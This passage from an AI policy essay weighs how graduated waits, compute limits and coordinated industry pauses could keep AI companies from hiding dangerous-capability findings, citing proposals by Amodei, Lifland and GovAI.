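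Graduated steps fill part of this gap. If each finding leads to a modest response, such as more monitoring or a short wait, a company gains less by denying the finding. Amodei proposes that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors, and that an agency be able to extend the wait. Lifland estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and considers the wait a good first step but too short. Anthropic's policy adds a different kind of step for cases where the company admits that industry-wide risk is high but argues that its own contribution is small. The report then needs approval from its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust as well as its executives, which makes this convenient argument harder to use without forbidding it.

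Lifland would rather limit the computing power that companies may use for AI research than block models that reach a capability threshold. Such a limit applies whether or not anyone finds a model dangerous, so companies have no reason to look less hard for danger. It would slow harmless research too, and companies could try to relabel research as something else. But inspectors can probably count computers more reliably than they can judge a model's abilities.

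Finally, all companies could share the obligation. At present, a company that reports a dangerous ability and stops will fall behind its competitors. Axios calls this a prisoner's dilemma because each company does better by continuing, even if all of them would prefer that everyone slowed down. *Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier proposal published by GovAI, would have every developer pause the related work whenever one of them finds a dangerous ability in a model, and resume after analysing the ability and putting safeguards in place. The paper describes versions ranging from a voluntary scheme backed only by public pressure to a legal requirement.

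If all companies pause when one reports crossing a threshold, that company doesn't lose ground to its competitors by being honest. But a company that has fallen behind might welcome a report that stops the leaders, and a company that finds something dangerous would know that all its competitors and their investors would prefer it to keep quiet. A shared pause therefore needs independent testers more than a single company's pause does.

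It would also have to cover developers abroad. Amodei rejects a full pause partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) answer in *How to pace the US frontier* that an American slowdown would slow Chinese companies too, because they learn from American models and would have fewer advances to copy or steal. Chinese companies would probably still close some of the gap, and American law would not require them to stop when they did.
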